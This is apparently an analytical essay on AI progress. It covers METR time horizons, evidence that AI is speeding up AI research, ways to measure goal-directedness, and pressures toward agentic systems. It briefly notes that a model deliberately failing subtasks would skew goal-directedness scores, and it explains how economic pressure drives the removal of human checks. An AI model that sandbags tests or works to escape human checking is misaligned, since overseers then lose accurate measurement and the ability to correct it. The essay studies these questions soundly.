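A century is also an odd unit for a field that moves this fast. If a measure of AI ability is growing tenfold a year, a model one year ahead of the trend scores ten times higher than expected. AI Impacts would have ignored a one-year jump in shipbuilding, but in AI it could be the difference between an agent that works for a day and one that works for two weeks.

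### Are sudden abilities an effect of scoring?

Language models once seemed to show many sudden changes in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger ones had it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

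Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steepness often came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%. At 70% per digit it will score 17%, and at 90%, 59%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3 models' arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

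Later work showed that scoring explains many sudden jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict some of these abilities. Training a model briefly on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than before. From the size of that shift, they could sometimes predict when the ability would appear without this extra training, in models trained with up to four times as much computation. We would expect this result if elicitation reveals an ability before ordinary prompts do.

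The dispute matters less for agents than it seems to, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the right rule for someone who needs a job done, even if it may mislead a scientist studying how skill develops. An agent that writes good invitations and plans an excellent menu for a reunion has still failed if it books the hall for the wrong day. Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that a careful tester might have foreseen the change, but the change is just as abrupt for the people it affects.

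### How METR measures a time horizon

The best test of these arguments is the record of the length of tasks that agents can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, in a METR paper. METR hires skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate if too few succeed. METR then puts a model in a scaffold, has it attempt each task six times, scores the attempts automatically and checks for cheating.

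For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β · log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time. A higher α means a more able agent, and β measures how much harder tasks get when their length doubles. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When *p* is 80%, the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% one.

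The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and its human testers start with little background, like new hires. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because it wants to measure work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

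The curve shows how often agents fail but not why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the same method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient summary of one benchmark, not a model of how reasoning breaks down. A rising horizon could therefore come from compounding reliability, new knowledge, or both.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

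METR's original results showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. On the expanded set, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks, and 89 days since 2024.

Part of this apparent acceleration came from switching to a new set of tasks. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. It also had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

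METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. That lies between January's figures of 89 and 131 days, so it doesn't suggest that the trend broke again during 2026. Growth is still roughly twice as fast as in the trend METR first reported.

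Other checks change the estimated pace of progress little but suggest that the individual time horizons are less exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could also make the doubling time wrong.

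Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, had seen reasonably good arguments that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning would bring agents to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two to four hours, depending on which set of METR's tasks is used. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but that even training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump.

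Claude Opus 4.6 looked more like a sudden jump. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the existing trend, a doubling every 89 days, already predicted about nine hours by then. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result fits that trend but would also fit a jump several times larger. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which made a discontinuity hardest to detect in the range where many people were looking for one.

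### A jump in the measure

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis in October 2026 shows how a horizon can leap while ability grows steadily. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and let the data determine how difficulty rises with length:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI system, and it can have any shape as long as longer tasks are never easier on average. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard. The fitted *f* was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task was barely harder for the models than a typical three-minute one.

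A small gain in ability could therefore take an agent from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger gain. The new curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the old ones, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These were roughly the models of the GPT-4 era, when people first argued about an agency overhang.

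Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into time, the points almost exactly matched METR's graph after rescaling. Ability has risen steadily on this measure, and the exponential growth in hours comes from how difficulty increases with task length.

Nobody knows the shape of *f* for tasks that take people weeks. If it has another flat stretch there, an agent that can do a two-day task may soon be able to do a two-month one, even if its underlying ability improves only gradually. This would be a real change in what people could delegate to it. If *f* is steep there, steady gains in ability would add little to the horizon.

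### Uneven abilities and shorter horizons at work

Soares's argument implies that when AI ability spreads, it should reach many kinds of task. So far it has spread unevenly. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement and have slow or hard-to-define feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

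Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the finding might not extend to work that is harder to check. Reinforcement learning would be expected to help least with such work, because it depends on having results to reward. METR's earlier comparison of several domains found similar exponential growth in each, but from very different starting levels. Under that pattern, AI systems would cross thresholds at different times in different domains, not in all of them at once.

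Companies' records of their own work also show much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report with the same main title, published in November, measured OpenAI's agents on tasks that its researchers had delegated to them. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents can evidently finish some tasks that would take a person days but still fail at many that would take a few hours.

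The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he instead used estimates for the same models the companies had measured, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, so the larger ratios come partly from comparing the strongest models with weaker ones.

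OpenAI's internal figures and METR's measure different things, although Naam takes the internal figures as the truth about AI and METR's as an artefact of tidy benchmarks. Researchers at OpenAI choose what to delegate, may ask for things that turn out to be impossible, and know far more about their projects than they write in a prompt. METR deliberately removes those difficulties, so its horizon is closer to what a model can do when the job is well specified. The internal horizon also reflects how well the model handles poorly specified jobs.

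Judging by the internal numbers, simple compounding seems to describe real work poorly. If an agent completed half of all three-hour tasks and made errors at a constant rate, it should complete 80% of tasks lasting about 58 minutes. OpenAI's figure is closer to 12 minutes. Some short tasks must be hard for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context, and making each step more reliable won't help with those.

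The internal figures are more relevant to a secretary deciding whether to keep checking letters. By these figures, an agent will be able to work alone safely much later than METR's trend implies. The change could also be larger when it comes, because supplying the missing context might let the model apply ability it already shows on METR's tasks.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback argument became testable in 2026, when METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since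 October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other causes had probably contributed at the start. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret it in more than one way.

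The data do not clearly show whether the trend became faster or broke. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that Anthropic's Mythos models had brought a substantial jump, followed by a moderately steeper trend. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. With so few models on the graph, both descriptions remain possible. A jump caused by one unusually large model need not happen again, whereas a faster trend caused by a feedback loop would continue.

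Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three stages:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
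2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must become 2² to 3² times as effective, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the effect on labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, this brings her estimate to about 10.

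Anthropic's staff informally reported an effect of about 12, which agrees with her result. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output and experiments for one-third, the second stage would give about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. Other estimates are lower. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated an effect of more than two from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, and some of his colleagues disagreed even with that. In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents' median estimate of the gain in the value of their own work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

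Cotra's main conclusion is that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires each gain in research speed to produce a further gain at least as large, which means an *r* above one in the simple model of feedback. One doubling of the pace cannot establish that this condition holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but a bottleneck in computing power or judgement might become visible only once research is fast enough to reach it.

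Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own work in October, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The company's situation may have changed within weeks, or the two statements may use different standards for a significant effect.

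OpenAI's position is somewhere in between. In its September report, it described researchers writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to increase by less because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. METR found models weakest at these tasks, so models would have to improve at them before a feedback loop could run without people.

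Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it can be to notice when gradual progress crosses a threshold. The policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress that is, plausibly because of AI, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at the models of mid-July and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold without the company having concluded so.

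## What is goal-directedness, and can it be measured apart from ability?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses the abilities it has to bring about an outcome. Suppose two agents are each given the same school reunion to organise, and both book a hall that is too small. The first agent cannot count the acceptances correctly even when that is its only task. The second can, but while organising the reunion it reads the first page of replies and guesses the rest. The results are equally bad, but only the second agent lacks goal-directedness, because the first did as well as it could.

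A time horizon does not distinguish between these agents, because it depends only on which tasks an agent completes. But the difference matters for an overhang, because the agent that guessed already has the skill and might start using it after a small change, while the agent that cannot count would first have to acquire it.

### Goals that predict and traits that make an agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes it works as designed, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, really having beliefs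 and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in many situations.

A thermostat only just qualifies as goal-directed. An observer can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. But it has perhaps half a dozen such beliefs, and they are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. A chess program is a better case, because assuming that it wants to win narrows the many legal moves in most positions to about half a dozen likely ones. Assuming that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay there.

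A chatbot playing a pirate is harder to classify. Someone who assumes the pirate wants treasure will predict its lines well until the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. Over the whole conversation, a goal such as doing what the user asks predicts the chatbot's behaviour better, so the goal of finding treasure belongs to the character and not to the chatbot.

The intentional stance is less helpful with the two reunion agents. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality, then weakens that assumption to fit what the system does. Both agents require this adjustment, but Dennett set aside the problem of how to interpret limited reasoning, so his account has no rule for telling inability from neglect.

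Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the stance works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have, and nobody knows that about a huge neural network. In 2020 he proposed looking at how a system thinks, and listed six traits that make it more goal-directed, each a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there.
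- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between them by their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** all its parts work toward the plan that it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes the plan when circumstances change.

A thermostat has almost none of these traits. A chess program plans and chooses by outcomes, but it has no model of itself and considers nothing beyond the board. The pirate chatbot can describe a ten-year plan to find the treasure without planning past its next few lines, so its words are poor evidence for any of the traits. The reunion agent that guessed lacks coherence if it judged that counting was best and then didn't count. Ngo's list can therefore separate the two reunion agents only if we can find out what the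 agent judged best, and it gives no way to do that.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used the intentional stance to define a numerical measure of goal-directedness. A tester names a candidate goal and works out how agents pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the real system's behaviour than a random guess does.

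For a single decision, let *s* be the situation, *d* the action, *N* the number of possible actions and *U* a measure of how well the outcome satisfies the candidate goal. An agent of competence *b* chooses *d* with probability

π_b(d | s) = exp(b · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(b · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all the actions *d′* available. If *b* is zero, the choice is random, and as *b* grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. The score is then

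MEG = max_b E[log π_b(d | s) − log(1/N)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because each π_b is as random as it can be for an agent that does that well.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best-fitting agent also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would score 0.69 too, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much.

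By the same calculation, a thermostat that always switches the boiler correctly gets the maximum score for its two actions. A chess program choosing among 30 legal moves could score up to 3.4 per move, because having more options allows for stronger evidence. For a chatbot, MacDermott and colleagues warn against defining the goal over the text it writes, since any fixed behaviour is a perfect way of producing the text it produces. To test the pirate, someone would have to name an effect outside the text, such as whether the user sends money.

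Suppose one mouse has a bad nose but always follows it, and another has a perfect nose but wanders off one time in five. If both reach the cheese 80% of the time, both score 0.19. A researcher who knew about the bad nose could add its readings to the model, and that mouse's score would rise to 0.69, because it always acts on what it smells. This solves the problem when an agent has bad information, but not when an agent can see every reply and miscounts them.

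The score also depends on how hard the task is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, the agent still behaved perfectly, but its goal-directedness score fell. More behaviours now reached the goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that allows for differences in ability:

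GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

E[R] is the model's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R_c] is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of one means the model fully used its abilities, and zero means it did no better than chance.

Nobody can observe E[R_c] directly, so the researchers estimated it from subtasks. Their models worked in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, where a command returned a block's height with a typical error of 10%. A model could measure as often as it liked, and averaging four measurements halves the error. In the simplest task, it had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The estimate took five steps:

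1. Ask the model to find the height of a single block, many times over, and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from the tower task and add errors drawn from that record to their true heights.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall they really are together.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is E[R_c], the result of measuring as carefully in the tower task as in the subtask.
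5. Pick pairs of blocks at random to get E[R₀].

Suppose that the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high, so the possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm and a random one averages 16. Two imaginary models both build towers that average 17 cm:

| | Measures badly even in the subtask | Measures well only in the subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Random result, E[R₀] | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Result with full use of ability, E[R_c] | 17.0 cm | 17.8 cm |
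| Actual result, E[R] | 17.0 cm | 17.0 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1 | 1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56 |

The figure of 17.8 comes from a model that would pick the tallest pair nine times in ten and the 16 cm pair otherwise. This time the two reunion agents get different scores although their results are the same.

In one of the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, they also had to build the towers, while the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measurement. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulated world's replies.

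Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close enough to 1 that the results don't rule out full goal-directedness. Most of the others fell short, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

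The score did not simply track ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to a given design, but when they also had to choose the design, they did no better than the other models and so got lower scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task too, but no more than their subtask results predicted. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait.

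Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level implied by its subtask scores.

The main difficulty with this measure is that managing a large task is itself an ability. Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on the full task because its text was longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. But a model led through the steps does not have to decide what to do next. A model with an agency overhang may lack skills of just this sort, such as knowing when one measurement is not enough, and that would lower its score for goal-directedness. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark is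 the best evidence against this reading, since the model had evidently worked out what to do.

The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may skip a measurement because it is pursuing that aim very well, and a chatbot told to play a lazy clerk would score low for following its instructions. A model that deliberately failed the subtasks would look less able, and therefore more goal-directed, than it was. A high score doesn't imply sophistication either, since a working thermostat would score high by using every ability it has.

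### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent may take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about its surroundings or because it isn't heading for the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by using a model's internal activity to work out how it represented its surroundings. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had it move one step at a time toward a goal square.

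In the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs without a door, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those grids went toward the key. The researchers suspect that it associates keys with progress in games.

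They then trained probes, small networks that use the model's internal activity to predict what is on each square. The best type of probe was right about 70% of the time. Even in the largest grids, its predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average. Arghal and colleagues used these predictions to map the grid as the model apparently represented it, and 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

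That is plausible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so even a wrong map will agree with some moves by luck. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often (about 87% on average across grid sizes) than they matched the decoded map. Agreement with the decoded map rose above 87% when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes agreement easier anyway.

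Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model had reasoned about the problem, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing five moves at random. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time but was less accurate than before on sequences of five or more. The model seems to start with a rough plan of the route and then focus on the next step.

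A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity recorded when it processed a grid with the agent or the goal somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so the experiment does not establish that the model chooses its moves using the map that the probes found.

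### Do goals exist only in the observer's description?

GPT-OSS-20B's detours could mean that it has a weak goal of collecting keys, or that an old association interfered with its only goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that ambiguities like this make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer can describe any goal in more or less detail. A mouse running across a grid may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and all three goals would produce the same run. In some situations, such as when the grid contains no cheese, purposeful and random behaviour look identical. And if two mice compete for the cheese while watching each other, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

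Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so no single pattern identifies it. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance.

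The experiment is the least convincing part of the case. Networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, so raw weights are a poor place to look for a network's task. Running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task at once. Arghal and colleagues instead probed the activity of one network performing a known task, and their probes easily beat chance.

The grid without cheese is not much of a problem either. MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of evidence, so a zero there means only that this situation cannot reveal a goal, and a researcher can fix that by adding cheese. Further experiments can also narrow down how to describe a goal. A researcher could feed the mouse first, or offer it other food. With an agent planning a reunion, they could cancel the hall booking and see whether the agent looks for another hall or merely reports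 that it made a booking. Tests cannot rule out every alternative description, but testers need to rule out only those that would lead to different behaviour where it matters.

Dennett had considered the objection that beliefs and desires are in the eye of the beholder. He argued that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective". On this view, an observer can choose which goal to test for without determining the result. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. He accepted that two accounts of what someone wants may sometimes predict equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

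Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them, though they would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations. Their objection still matters for anyone who hopes to discover a goal that nobody suspected. All these tests begin with a goal, or some feature of the world, that the tester chose, so a system strongly directed toward something else could get a low score.

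### Does goal-directedness rise with ability?

Nobody appears to have measured goal-directedness across enough generations of models to tell whether it rises smoothly, jumps or stays flat. Everitt and colleagues came closest, testing models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two highest scorers were the newest Google and Anthropic models tested, which hints at a rise. But they tested at most three models from each company, in one simple environment, in the spring of 2025. Developers have since trained models much more heavily for long tasks, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on those models.

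Even a long series of scores could hide a jump in what agents can do. The measure divides by ability, so a model family that always got 80% of its possible gain over chance would score 0.8 in every generation, however much more its agents achieved. The score also has little room to rise once it is near one, so a sudden change in goal-directedness itself is most likely where the score is low. The imaginary model at 0.56, for example, could build taller towers without learning anything new. Encouragement alone did not produce a sudden change in Gemini 2.0 Flash's goal-directedness, and Everitt and colleagues left training for goal-directedness to later work.

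There is better evidence on a related question, whether larger models fail in a more consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If an agent books a reunion for the same wrong day in every run, its error is entirely bias. If it picks a different wrong day each time, much of its error is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A capable system pursuing the wrong goal should have low error-incoherence, because it would keep failing in the same direction.

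Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they may have been less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI reasoning models became less consistent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure that minimises a mathematical function. As these models grew, variance made up a growing share of their remaining error, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

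These results give no sign that larger models suddenly start to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But consistency is different from goal-directedness. An agent can be consistent because it skips the counting every time, or inconsistent because it is doing its best with unreliable measurements. The Qwen3 comparison also varied size within one family of models, so it cannot show what changes when developers start training for longer tasks.

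## What pushes capable systems toward pursuing goals?

AI safety researchers have proposed four pressures that might push capable systems toward pursuing goals. Customers pay for systems that act, training rewards persistence, models learn from text by people who have goals, and inconsistent choices waste resources. Customer demand explains why companies build agents, but an agent that organises a school reunion on request and then stops has no goal of its own. The other three pressures might explain how it could acquire one.

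### Demand for systems that act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself. Karnofsky argued that a very capable AI system could work like Google Maps, and would be much safer than an agent because it would have no reason to trick anyone.

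*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that people will choose agents anyway because they want the task done, just as drivers want to arrive rather than just get good directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also limits the speed of the work. Suppose a school secretary spends 20 hours organising a reunion, including one hour checking letters. Skipping the checks would save 5% of the time. If an AI system does the other 19 hours of work in one hour, checking takes half the total time, and skipping it would double the speed. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the system improves, even if nobody trusts it more.

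Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which sources to consult and how long to think should learn more than one that can't. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves from human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

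This argument is weaker evidence about goals than it seems, because Gwern counts so many things as actions. A network that chooses which part of a picture to examine closely is taking an action in this sense, but it need not have any preference about the world outside the picture. The "want" in Gwern's title is also figurative. *Tools want to become agents* uses the word in much the same way, pointing out that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent because it is one of its controller's most effective resources. A tool with no wish to act could soundly recommend this, and the controller could still decline.

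*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers the main alternative. Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could do the work people want done, such as driving cars, designing spacecraft and proving theorems. Each service would work on a bounded task with bounded resources and then finish. Some services would be agents, and others would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover any task. Drexler concludes that general, self-modifying agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what the services would provide.

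AI products increasingly act without asking for approval at every step. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that new users let the company's agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The longest runs nearly doubled in length in three months.

But most of these agents still do the kind of work Drexler had in mind. As *Artificial Id* (2026) points out, an agent may spend days pursuing one objective that somebody gave it, and then stop. Drexler was less accurate about how developers would build such systems. He expected many specialised components that developers could test separately and use to check one another. Developers now mostly put one general model into different scaffolds, so an agent that checks another's work may share its faults.

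Drexler also accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that services might interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour. A task can also be bounded in name only, such as keeping a company profitable for ten years. A service given that task would need to make and protect long-term plans much as a general agent would.

### What rewards reinforce

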